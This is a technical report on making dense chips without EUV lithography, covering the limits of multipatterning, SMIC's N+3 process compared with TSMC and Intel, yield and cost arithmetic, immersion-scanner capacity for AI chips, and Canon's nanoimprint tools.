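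Chipmakers can widen the margin by making neighbouring lines from different materials and choosing an etch that removes only one of them. The cut can then overlap the adjacent line without damaging it. The next line it could damage is two pitches away, so the margin rises from a quarter to three quarters of the pitch, or from 7 to 21 nm in Mack and Adel's case. This requires at least one extra mask, because each material needs its own cuts.

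### Pitch walking and rough edges

Errors in the mandrel or the films make the final spacing uneven, which engineers call pitch walking. In the worked example, a mandrel printed 41 nm wide instead of 40 nm changes the distances between successive fins from a steady 32 nm to a repeating 32, 33, 32 and 31 nm. If the first film is 1 nm too thick instead, the sequence becomes 33, 32, 33 and 30 nm. More rounds of spacers add more sources of error and more different gap sizes.

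Uneven gaps also etch at different rates, which can magnify the original error. For pitches of 18 to 24 nm, the specifications reported by Semiconductor Digest allow line widths to vary by only 0.5 nm (three standard deviations) and require line roughness below 1 nm. Measurement and correction can help reduce these errors. The simulation company Coventor modelled SAQP at a 32 nm pitch and showed how process control could bring the failure rate below 1%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving SAQP patterning yield using virtual fabrication and advanced process control*. A factory may not achieve the same rate.

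Spacers make the width of individual lines more uniform. The edges of an ordinary printed line wander independently, so its width varies along its length. The two edges of a spacer tend to bend together because the film has a nearly constant thickness. Mack and Adel treat a correlation of 0.8 between the edges as reasonable for SADP. This correlation reduces the variation in line width by a factor of 2.2 compared with independent edges of the same roughness. It does not make the gaps between spacers more uniform.

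### SMIC's filings for a more flexible layout

SAQP suits wiring less well than fins, because wiring needs a mix of widths and spacings. According to *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures*, SAQP has trouble matching the usual wiring of on-chip memory. It also tends to fill the space with lines at the tightest pitch, whether or not the circuit needs them. *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures* (2026) explains that the unused lines add capacitance, which slows signals and wastes energy, and that removing them normally takes another mask.

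In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the lithography blogger chentfred identifies this second application as SMIC's. The first has much of the same text and is probably SMIC's too. Both propose SAQP for zones with pitches of 24 to 38 nm and a form of LELE for those with pitches of 38 to 200 nm.

Combining SAQP with LELE takes five masks by chentfred's count, no more than SAQP alone, which could need up to five (one for the mandrels and up to four for cuts and blocks). The first mask prints the SAQP mandrels, and the second prints half of the lines in the LELE zone. The third defines the other half and exposes parts of the SAQP zone to ion implantation, which hardens them against a later etch so that unwanted lines don't form. The fourth and fifth make the remaining cuts and blocks in both zones.

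At a 24 nm pitch, a row of logic cells could be 156 nm high, a height that chentfred places within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes. However, the looser zones would lower the chip's average density. SMIC first filed the application in China in October 2024. A patent application describes what a company wants to protect, which it may not be able to manufacture.

### Recovering density through circuit design

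A chip can become denser without finer lines if its circuits use the lines more efficiently. In *The daunting complexity of scaling to 7NM without EUV*, Liebmann, Chu and Gutwin (2015) chose the pitches, cell heights and patterning steps together, so that no circuit would require a shape the process could not make. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation.

Designers arrange logic in rows of standard cells, small ready-made circuits of equal height. A cell's height is the metal pitch times the number of wiring tracks that fit across the row. *Design and pitch scaling for affordable node transition and EUV insertion scenario* covers cells of 7.5, 6.5 and 6 tracks at a 32 nm pitch, which makes them 240, 208 and 192 nm high. Going from 7.5 to 6 tracks saves a fifth of the area without making the lines finer. imec estimated that such techniques add about 3% to the cost of a wafer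 and reduce circuit area by about 21%, which is worthwhile if the shorter cells still leave enough room for wiring.

Ahmad and Wagner found three techniques of this kind in N+3:

- **Fewer fins.** Early fin transistors had three or four fins each. N+3 uses two, which makes the cell shorter but reduces the current that each transistor can deliver.
- **Contacts over the active gate.** Designers used to place the contact to a gate beside the working part of the transistor. Moving it on top saves height, but the contact must then avoid the source and drain contacts close by.
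- **Single diffusion breaks.** Neighbouring cells need electrical isolation, which used to take up two gate pitches and now takes one. A cell with two gates shrinks from four gate pitches to three. The narrower break disturbs the transistors beside it, so designers need accurate models of the effect.

N+3 also fits three M1 wiring lines into the width of two gates, while TSMC's N6 fits two. The extra line gives designers more routes for wires but requires a tighter pitch. These techniques helped SMIC match N6's density without EUV, but they do not give DUV a lasting advantage, because N6 already uses two-fin transistors and single breaks, and chipmakers with EUV can combine any of these techniques with finer patterns.

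### Where the method stops

Dividing the single-exposure limit by two, four and eight gives the approximate range of each method for parallel lines.

| Final pitch | DUV method for the lines |
|---|---|
| 80 nm or more | One exposure |
| 38 to 80 nm | LELE, SALELE or SADP |
| 19 to 38 nm | SAQP |
| Below 19 nm | Eightfold patterning |

Sources differ on how fine a pitch SAQP can reach. *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* claims SAQP only down to 24 nm, while chentfred calculates 19 nm from the scanner's optical limit. Eightfold patterning adds a third round of spacers. Researchers have used it with immersion scanners to make regular lines at a 16 nm pitch, but these test patterns lack the wire cuts and vias that a real chip needs.

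SMIC could still move more layers from double to quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner expect that a successor to N+3 with N5's density would need an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, which would require SAQP. The successor would probably also need SAQP for M1, unless SMIC gave up the three-to-two arrangement. They think each change is feasible but expect the combination to be harder than the step to N+3.

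Vias become a problem earlier than lines do, because closely packed vias need several exposures, each aligned with the wires above and below. *Impact of EUV patterning scenario on different design styles* (Chiou, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that elongated vias make the contact area less sensitive to overlay error. Chipmakers can also print an oversized hole and let an existing trench limit its width, so the via aligns itself with the wire in one direction. The via must still be placed accurately along the wire, and with either method, vias too close together to print in one exposure still need several.

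Bends and corners are also difficult to print, because the optics round them off and fine lines running in different directions need different illumination to print well. Designers avoid the problem by running all the wires on one level in one direction and the wires on the next level at right angles to them. A signal that turns a corner must then change levels through a via, so this layout needs more vias.

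chentfred, in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, is more optimistic and argues that three or four DUV masks could produce wiring in two directions at pitches approaching those of a 2 nm process. SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker that supplies SMIC, has published its own variation on SAQP, which chentfred, in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, presents as a possible route to 5 nm. Both ideas may reduce the number of masks for wiring, but they would still have to work together with dense vias at an acceptable yield.

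EUV users face the same limits at finer pitches. TSMC used two EUV exposures for several layers of N3B, and spacers work with EUV as well. *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning flow for sub-7nm application* (Liu, Thibaut and colleagues, 2019) compared immersion SAQP with EUV SADP for lines with a pitch below 30 nm. EUV needs fewer rounds of spacers because it starts with a much finer printed pattern. If it prints a 30 nm pitch in one exposure, one round halves that to 15 nm, while an immersion scanner would need three rounds and many more cut and via masks.

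## What DUV-only production has achieved and what it costs

TSMC and Intel mass-produced chips of the 7 nm class with DUV scanners alone, and SMIC has since developed three such processes. (Intel called its version 10 nm, but its density was similar to TSMC's 7 nm.) DUV is therefore a proven way to make chips about as dense as TSMC's N6. We have only projections for anything denser, and the evidence on SMIC's yields and costs is poor.

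### TSMC's 7 nm and Intel's 10 nm

TSMC kept to its schedule for N7. It began trial production in April 2017 and reported volume production from the second quarter of 2018, with more than 40 customer designs by the end of that year.

Intel had planned to ship its first 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that in July 2015 Intel postponed volume production by a year because of difficulties with multipatterning. It shipped small numbers of chips in early 2018, and that April it moved volume production to 2019 because yields were improving more slowly than it had expected. Some features needed four, five or six exposures. According to DVHardware, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, attributed the low yields to the lack of EUV and the defects caused by so much multipatterning.

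Multipatterning alone cannot explain a delay of about three years, because TSMC was using the same kind of scanner at the same time. Krzanich also admitted that Intel had been too ambitious in aiming for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, according to Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production*. TSMC's N7 was more than three times as dense as its 16 nm process, but TSMC had introduced a 10 nm process in between, whereas Intel attempted almost the same jump in one step. More than 95% of the tools for N7 were compatible with TSMC's 10 nm process, so TSMC expected yields to rise quickly. Intel also chose a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, which requires SAQP, while TSMC stopped at 40 nm, which SADP can reach.

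Intel eventually used the process to make chips in large volumes and renamed it Intel 7. Intel's experience suggests that multipatterning becomes risky when a company adds a lot of it at once, which a chipmaker without EUV has to do to catch up quickly.

### SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC was shipping chips made on its first 7 nm process, N+1, by 2022. It introduced N+2 in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, and N+3 in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

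For their June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner cut a Kirin 9030 Pro in two perpendicular directions and measured the cross-sections under an electron microscope. They did the same with a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
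| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The densities are calculated from the size of two standard cells, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%). For N+3 and N6, the result is equivalent to

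density = 1.474 transistors / (gate pitch × cell height)

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% lead comes entirely from its shorter cells. The formula implies that a circuit takes up 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2. It describes an idealised mix of circuits, but blocks of the real chip shrank by similar amounts. Compared with the previous Kirin, the main cache arrays shrank by 18%, and the mid-sized processor cores, whose design barely changed, shrank by about 22%.

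TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 is still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. This agrees with Ahmad and Wagner, who put TSMC's N5 at roughly 138 million transistors per mm², about a fifth more than N+3.

### Why a finer pitch than Intel's is not a better process

N+3's M0 pitch is 32.5 nm, finer than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on its newest process, 18A. But M0 only connects transistors within a cell, and SMIC used the finer pitch mainly to fit five M0 wires between a cell's power lines, where N6 has four. The extra wire makes the cell easier to connect but hardly makes it smaller.

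Intel has less need for a fine M0 pitch because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving all the front wiring free for signals. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that do not need it. With its densest cells, 18A fits about 60% more transistors into the same area than N+3. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that 18A also has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel to control the current better.

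The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the process, because Apple's core also has a better design.

Apple's M1 from 2020, made on N5, is a closer match because its fast core also draws about 4.5 watts. That core is 57% faster than Huawei's because it does 35% more work per clock cycle and runs at a clock speed about 16% higher. The extra work per cycle comes largely from the core's design, although a denser process leaves more room for complex cores. In graphics, the newest rival phone chips are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the Kirin.

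SMIC's choice of cells may also make its chips slower. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin, while N6 also offers faster three-fin cells for the circuits that limit a chip's speed.

### What SMIC's yields and prices might be

SMIC has never disclosed the yield of its 7 nm processes. The most widely repeated figures come from the *Financial Times*, which reported in early 2024, according to an Asia Times summary, that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes and that its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the premium applied to whole wafers, each good chip would have cost more than four times as much as TSMC's. Analysts cited by Reuters put the yield below 50%, and a technology writer predicted 30 to 40% for a future 5 nm process. None of these sources published measurements, and all the figures predate N+3.

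Later claims are no more reliable. Wccftech reported that an anonymous tipster put SMIC's 5 nm yield at 60 to 70%, but another leaker said the figure was made up.

The best evidence from 2026 is indirect. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, 2026) reports that SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter, ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity, and raised its prices. Net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. SMIC can evidently afford its advanced production, but it makes far more older-generation chips, and profits from those could offset heavy losses on N+3. US sanctions also leave Chinese AI companies with few other suppliers, so a high price is weak evidence about the yield.

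### How many wafers SMIC makes

Estimates of capacity also disagree. In February 2026, Nikkei reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis had modelled about 50,000 for SMIC in 2025, more than twice Nikkei's figure. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the investment bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for all Chinese production at 28 nm and below. If UBS is right, SemiAnalysis' number is too high.

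SMIC's plans make the target of 100,000 wafers a month look unlikely by early 2028. The company expected to add about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes. Starting from 20,000, it would have to devote two years of expansion at that rate entirely to advanced chips, or convert older lines. TrendForce reports that SMIC spent $8.1 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and planned to spend about the same in 2026. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said some important machines might sit idle in 2026 because SMIC had not yet been able to buy the equipment that goes with them.

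Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add to SMIC's output. It can reportedly make 7 nm chips and could reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders.

### How small losses compound

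If each processing step leaves 99.5% of the chips undamaged, 74% survive 60 extra steps (0.995⁶⁰). A DUV-only process adds nearly that many when it replaces three EUV layers. In imec's comparison, one metal layer took 21 main steps using SAQP with three block masks, but only two using a single EUV exposure, so replacing three layers adds 57 steps.

The loss is much worse for large chips. The table compares a 1 cm² chip with one that fills the scanner's whole field, on the assumption that defects fall at random.

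| Share of 1 cm² chips that survive each step | 1 cm² chips left after 60 steps | Full-field chips left after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 97% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 74% | 8% |
| 99% | 55% | under 1% |

A process that makes phone chips at an acceptable yield may therefore be close to useless for the largest AI processors. Real losses are smaller because defects cluster and chips include spare circuits, and a DUV-only process avoids the random defects caused by EUV's scarce photons. Even so, the Kirin 9030, at about 1.4 cm², is weak evidence that SMIC can make chips six times as large on N+3 at a reasonable cost.

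### Added time and wafer cost

Using more masks also keeps each wafer in the factory longer. Dick James says in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that making 7 nm chips with only DUV takes longer than with EUV and probably has lower yields, but neither SMIC nor TSMC has published a direct comparison.

The number of masks gives a rough estimate of production time. If a wafer takes 1 to 1.5 days per mask, TSMC's N5, with about 70 masks, would take 70 to 105 days. A DUV-only equivalent with 90 to 112 masks would take three weeks to two months longer. Replacing only the five EUV layers of an N6-class process would add 10 to 15 masks and between 10 days and three weeks.

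A longer cycle does not reduce output if the factory has enough tools, but it slows learning. Engineers often have to wait for a finished wafer to find out whether a change has worked. Lengthening the cycle from 90 days to 130 would cut the rounds of experiments they can complete in a year from four to fewer than three.

If an EUV mask, including its film and etch steps, costs as much to process as two immersion masks, N5 costs the equivalent of 80 to 84 immersion masks and the DUV-only version 90 to 112, or 13 to 33% more per wafer. Imec's 2017 estimate for metal layers implies a difference of about 30%. Both are well below the 40 to 50% premium in the 2024 reports, but SMIC's price also has to cover its profit and other inefficiencies.

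Yield matters more than the cost of the wafer. If a DUV-only wafer costs 30% more and only 74% as many chips work, each good chip costs about 1.8 times as much. If only a third as many work, each costs 3.9 times as much.

### What N+4 and N+5 would require

Ahmad and Wagner projected two further SMIC processes that the company has not announced. They calculated the densities the same way as for N+3.

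| | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 | 54 | 198 | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | 53 | 170 | 163.6 | Intel 18A's larger, faster cells |

For N+4, SMIC would use SAQP on more wiring levels, return from five M0 wires per cell to four, and halve the gap that isolates the two types of transistor in each cell. Intel reached a gate pitch of 54 nm without EUV. Intel and TSMC have both narrowed the isolation gap, but on processes that use EUV.

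N+3 came a little over two years after N+2, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the next step to take longer, which would put N+4 in 2028 or later. Experts disagree about whether N+4 is practical. According to Cadence, TSMC said in 2018 that immersion scanners could not manufacture N5. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, has said SMIC could make 5 nm chips with its existing scanners, but at a very high cost. Dick James thinks multipatterning could even reach 3 nm if China accepts the losses. TSMC probably meant that N5 would be uneconomic without EUV, which would matter less to a government that wants the chips at almost any price.

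N+5 depends on moving the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front, so the cells could shrink even as M0 relaxed to about 34 nm. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, expose the contacts from behind, align new patterns to the transistors on the other side and add metal there. The backside design would reduce SMIC's dependence on fine lithography but introduce several processes that it has never used in volume. Huawei plans to go further and stack layers of logic. Its published density targets count several layers of transistors per square millimetre, so they are not comparable with these figures.

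### Replacing EUV passes with immersion worldwide

Chipmakers outside China might be able to relieve the EUV shortage by moving some layers back to immersion scanners. ASML has nearly 99% of the immersion market and typically ships about 130 of the machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sold 45 in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of 180 a year.

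If three or four immersion passes replace each EUV pass, 130 immersion scanners rated at 295 wafers an hour can match the output of 44 to 58 EUV scanners rated at 220. That is roughly half of the 110 EUV scanners that ASML may build in 2028.

The next table converts this into AI capacity, using the earlier estimate of 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt. It assumes that the scanners run 90% of the time and make only AI chips. It also assumes speeds of 150 and 200 wafers an hour, because factories rarely reach the rated speed.

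| Wafers per hour | Immersion passes a year from 130 scanners | EUV passes they replace | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 154 million | 38 to 51 million | 19 to 26 |
| 200 | 205 million | 51 to 68 million | 26 to 34 |
| 295 | 302 million | 76 to 101 million | 38 to 50 |

For comparison, 110 EUV scanners would support about 48 gigawatts a year at the earlier estimate of 2.3 scanners per gigawatt.

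But chipmakers need nearly all of these immersion scanners for other layers and products. If they could divert a tenth of a year's output, those scanners would replace four to six EUV scanners. More than half of the EUV passes for a gigawatt of Rubin chips are on N3 wafers, whose dense contacts and vias would need more than three or four immersion exposures, and overlay errors might make even that impossible.

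DRAM is a better candidate for replacing EUV with immersion passes. If every supplier used a single EUV layer, as Micron does, the same EUV scanners could support 50% more gigawatts. At 200 wafers an hour, the replacement passes would need 1.3 to 1.7 immersion scanners per gigawatt. Supporting 50 gigawatts a year would therefore take 65 to 86 immersion scanners, or half to two thirds of ASML's annual output. Since Micron already makes DRAM this way, the supply of immersion scanners would probably limit production before yield did.

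Etching is a smaller obstacle, although it needs many more machines. By imec's step counts, replacing one EUV pass with SAQP and three block masks adds 11 etch or removal steps and five films. If one etch chamber handles 20 wafers an hour, each immersion scanner used this way needs about 27 extra chambers. Several companies, including Chinese ones, make these tools, so their output should be easier to expand than ASML's. But SMIC's idle machines show that a shortage of supporting equipment can hold up a factory when export controls restrict what it can buy.

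Yield would probably be the first limit on producing large logic chips at N5's density. Replacing 10 to 14 EUV layers by imec's route would add 190 to 266 steps. To cut the yield of a full-field chip by no more than half, each added step could cause at most one fatal defect every three to five wafers. Halving the yield would also halve the gigawatts in the table, because each working chip would require twice as many scanner passes.

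## Nanoimprint lithography

A nanoimprint tool presses a patterned glass plate, called a template, into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. One imprint can form lines, line ends and holes together, so in principle it could replace a sequence of multipatterning steps. Canon acquired the technology in 2014 when it bought Molecular Imprints, a company that grew out of research at the University of Texas. Canon launched its tool for chipmakers, the FPA-1200NZ2C, in October 2023. No contract chipmaker has committed to using it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps*.

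### The imprint cycle

*Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (Sreenivasan, 2017) describes the process in detail. Sreenivasan worked on it at the University of Texas and at Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary. The chipmaker first coats the wafer with an adhesion layer one or two nanometres thick. The template has a release coating, so hardened resist sticks at least 25 times more strongly to the wafer than to the template. The tool then repeats these steps on each of about 100 fields on the wafer, including partial ones at the edge:

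1. Inkjet nozzles deposit 10,000 to 100,000 droplets of resist on one field of 26 by 33 mm. Each holds about a trillionth of a litre, and software places more of them where the pattern needs more resist.
2. The wafer moves under the template. Air pressure bows the thin centre of the template downwards by 10 to 15 micrometres, so the middle touches the droplets first and pushes the air outwards.
3. The tool releases the pressure and the template flattens. The droplets merge, and capillary forces draw the liquid into the pattern.
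4. Microscopes look through the template at alignment marks on the wafer, and the tool corrects the position while the resist is still liquid. Filling and alignment together take about 1.1 seconds, most of the cycle.
5. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist in as little as a tenth of a second.
6. The tool lifts the template off in about another tenth of a second and moves to the next field.

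The template stops just short of the wafer, leaving a thin film of resist beneath the pattern. For features 20 nm wide and 50 nm tall, this film is 13 to 25 nm thick, and the chipmaker has to etch through it before etching the layer below. Its thickness can vary by only about 3 nm. An evenly spread coat of resist would leave too much under some parts of the pattern and too little under others, so the tool applies the resist as droplets.

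### Why the template sets the resolution

In nanoimprint, liquid resist fills the grooves in the glass, whatever their width, and takes their shape. Light only hardens the resist, so its wavelength does not limit feature size as it does in a scanner, where light carries the pattern. According to Sreenivasan, researchers have copied features smaller than 3 nm this way.

The practical limits on nanoimprint lithography are how finely a manufacturer can make the template, which carries the pattern at its final size, and how strong the hardened resist is. Sreenivasan recommends features no more than about 2.5 times as tall as they are wide, because taller ones can collapse or tear when the template lifts.

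Canon says its FPA-1200NZ2C can print lines as narrow as 14 nm, and expects better templates to reduce that to 10 nm. Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, equates the 14 nm line width with a wire pitch of about 26 nm, which is similar to what a low-NA EUV scanner can print and slightly finer than the tightest wires on TSMC's N5.

Nanoimprint also avoids much of the random variation in EUV exposures. A template maker writes each original pattern only once, with an electron beam, so it can use a slow resist that needs a high dose. But template lines still have rough edges. Koch and Patel (2025) write in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, a SemiAnalysis report, that customers testing Canon's tool think features below 20 nm will require SADP because of this roughness.

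A template can also have grooves of several depths. Kioxia, the Japanese flash-memory maker, imprinted wiring trenches and the holes beneath them in one step and etched both into the layer below across a whole wafer. Conventional lithography needs separate exposures for the two, which introduces an overlay error between them. Kioxia's lines were 40 to 49 nm wide, so the experiment did not test the finest wiring.

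### Speed and cost

Koch and Patel estimate that each imprint takes 1.3 seconds and that other tasks, such as changing wafers, add 10%. A wafer with 100 fields therefore takes about 143 seconds, so each station processes 25 wafers an hour. Canon's tool combines four stations and processes 100. For comparison, they use ASML's advertised speeds of 220 wafers an hour for EUV and 330 for DUV, although the immersion scanner in the earlier comparison is rated at 295.

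They put the price of a four-station tool at about a tenth of an EUV scanner's. Since it processes 100 wafers in the time an EUV scanner takes for 220, the tool cost per wafer is

0.1 × 220 / 100 = 0.22

or a little under a quarter of EUV's. If an EUV scanner costs $200 million, lasts five years and runs 90% of the time at its rated speed, it costs about $23 per pass. The imprint tool costs about $5, so it saves $18 before the chipmaker pays for templates.

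Canon also says its tool uses up to 90% less power. Koch and Patel take this to mean about 100 kilowatts, against more than a megawatt for an EUV scanner. Because the imprint tool is slower, the saving per wafer is closer to 80%, or about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves only 35 cents per wafer, so power affects the cost much less than the tool's price does.

### Defects and template life

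Some imprint defects appear only once, because resist may not fill every corner of the pattern in time or a feature may tear when the template lifts. Waiting longer for the resist to flow prevents unfilled spots but slows the tool. In 2017, Sreenivasan reported close to one defect per square centimetre at 80 wafers an hour.

Canon has since reported much lower figures. In *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a March 2026 presentation for Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, Resnick (2026) showed 32 measurements of random defects over five months. The highest was 0.03 per square centimetre, on a test pattern of lines 20 to 29 nm wide. Resnick considers the defect level stable enough for mass production of 3D flash memory but does not give the tool's speed.

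Large logic chips would need fewer defects. If every defect were fatal, 0.03 defects per cm² on one layer would leave 77% of full-field chips working. Ten such layers would leave 8%, compared with 74% for chips of 1 cm². Actual losses would be smaller, because many defects are harmless and 0.03 was the worst reading.

Damage to the template is more serious because every later imprint copies it. A hard particle thicker than the film under the pattern can dent the glass, and small features can break off. An ordinary mask never touches the wafer and has a transparent membrane to keep particles off, but a template cannot have one because it has to touch the resist. If a chip fills the whole field, a fatal defect in the template ruins every chip it prints until someone notices. If the field holds ten memory chips, the same defect affects only one chip per imprint, and that chip's spare circuits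 may be able to replace the faulty ones.

Koch and Patel report that customers who have tried the tool get about 50 wafers from a template. Canon claims more than ten times as many, and a photolithography mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. Resnick gives a template life of 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier test that reached 125 lots with a pattern of contact holes.

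Different definitions of a worn-out template may explain part of this disagreement. Resnick's figure appears to allow a template to gain 0.1 defects per square centimetre, or almost one per field. He also says several stations now achieve Canon's target of one damaging particle per 2,500 wafers. At that rate, a template would reach the limit after about 2,150 wafers, close to his 80 lots. Canon may therefore have calculated template life from particle counts alone, which would leave out features that break for other reasons. Even at the target rate, more than half of all templates would pick up at least one particle defect within 2,000 wafers. Memory chips might tolerate such a defect, but a processor that fills the whole field might not.

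The condition of the wafers probably matters too. At a 2024 conference, Canon's Toshihiro Ifuku said that most defects in its evaluation were already on the wafers when they entered the tool, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*. *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) provides some evidence for this, tracing 61% of the defects in a test to the previous layer and only 0.8% to poor filling. But production wafers have been through many earlier steps, and a particle that would spoil one chip in a scanner can damage a template and spoil many more. Cleaner wafers would help, but chipmakers would have to clean them to a higher standard than scanners require.

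The next table gives the most a chipmaker could pay for each template, including inspection, before using up the $18 saving per wafer.

| Estimate of template life | Wafers | Highest cost per template |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' experience, from Koch and Patel | 50 | $900 |
| Canon's goal for production | 1,000 | $18,000 |
| Resnick's 80 lots | 2,000 | $36,000 |

If the EUV scanner ran at only 75 wafers an hour, as Patel assumes, and the imprint tool ran at full speed, the first figure would rise to about $3,100. Canon plans to treat templates as consumables and copy them from a master. Resnick says copying costs little compared with making the master, but he does not give a price.

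### Overlay and alignment marks

Canon specifies an overlay error of 4 nm or less for nanoimprint, while ASML's current EUV scanners achieve 0.9 to 1.1 nm. This fits Koch and Patel's judgement that nanoimprint's overlay error is about four times too large.

Canon's test results are better than its specification. Resnick reports average errors of 2.4 nm in one direction and 2.2 nm in the other when matching an imprint to a layer printed by an immersion scanner, although the largest error was 6.3 nm. A label on the plot suggests these measurements date from December 2021. Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024) say that critical DRAM layers with a half-pitch of 14 nm need an overlay of 2.1 to 2.8 nm, in a Canon paper titled *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*. Canon's averages are within that range but about twice ASML's figures.

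The tool's advantage over scanners is that it can measure and correct alignment more than 500 times a second while the template is in place. Its weakness is that it reads marks only at the corners of each field. Two measurements at each of the four corners give eight numbers, enough to calculate how far the field is shifted, rotated, stretched or skewed. The tool corrects these errors by moving the wafer and squeezing the edges of the template with 16 small actuators.

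Canon corrects more complicated distortions by using a laser and an array of tiny mirrors to heat selected parts of the field, so the silicon expands by different amounts in different places. But the corner marks can't show these distortions, so engineers have to measure them in advance and can correct only those that recur from field to field or wafer to wafer. ASML's scanners measure one wafer while exposing another and read about ten times as many marks. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix this limitation but might have to redesign much of the tool. Canon's marks are also too large, which wastes wafer area.

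### Why memory came first and what customers have found

Sreenivasan explains that memory makers can accept 1 to 10 defects per square centimetre, a hundred to a thousand times more than logic makers, because memory chips have spare cells. Memory makers are also under strong pressure to cut costs. Canon and its partners chose flash memory as the first product because its overlay requirements are looser than DRAM's.

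Toshiba, whose memory business is now Kioxia, was the first customer to investigate the tool. By 2012, it could make wires 10 metres long at a half-pitch of 26 nm with a yield above 90%. Around 2018, Toshiba had a Canon tool in a factory and planned to begin production later that year, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Happened To Nanoimprint Litho?*. In 2025, Koch and Patel still described Kioxia as testing the technology. Defects probably explain only part of the delay, because flash makers had less need for finer lines once they began stacking memory cells.

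Kioxia has continued to publish research, including *Design process integration enabling the productivity enhancement for nanoimprint lithography*, which proposes layout rules to improve yield. SK hynix joined Toshiba in developing the process, but Koch and Patel name only Kioxia and Micron as companies now trying the tool.

Micron is interested in using nanoimprint to make DRAM. According to SPIE, Micron engineer Tomohiro Iwaki said in 2024 that nanoimprint could produce a 40 nm pitch, which would place it between DUV and EUV. He said overlay generally met the requirements for the tightest pitch, but he found voids and burst features in a few places in the layout. He attributed these to misalignment and narrow margins, and thought design changes could reduce them. He had not yet verified the defect level.

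A year later, Iwaki called defects the biggest problem (Hogan, 2025, *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives*). Both random and repeated defects were too common, and templates did not last long enough. Iwaki suggested a different template surface, cleaner resist and materials that separate more easily. These complaints are better evidence about production than Canon's test patterns, because Micron would benefit from a cheaper alternative to EUV and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the defects.

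DRAM is also where nanoimprint could save the most EUV capacity at the least risk. Replacing four of the five EUV layers assumed earlier for DRAM would cut the EUV passes for a gigawatt of AI processors by a third. One four-station tool running at the advertised speed would need about 0.9 years to make the 680,000 imprints per gigawatt, so supplying 50 gigawatts a year would take 43 tools. Canon expects to sell 227 lithography machines of all kinds in 2026 and plans to make 1.5 to 2 times as many in 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Canon to Boost Lithography Equipment Production in 2027*. It could therefore plausibly build 43 nanoimprint tools within a few years. Template life and defects are more likely than tool supply to hold nanoimprint back.

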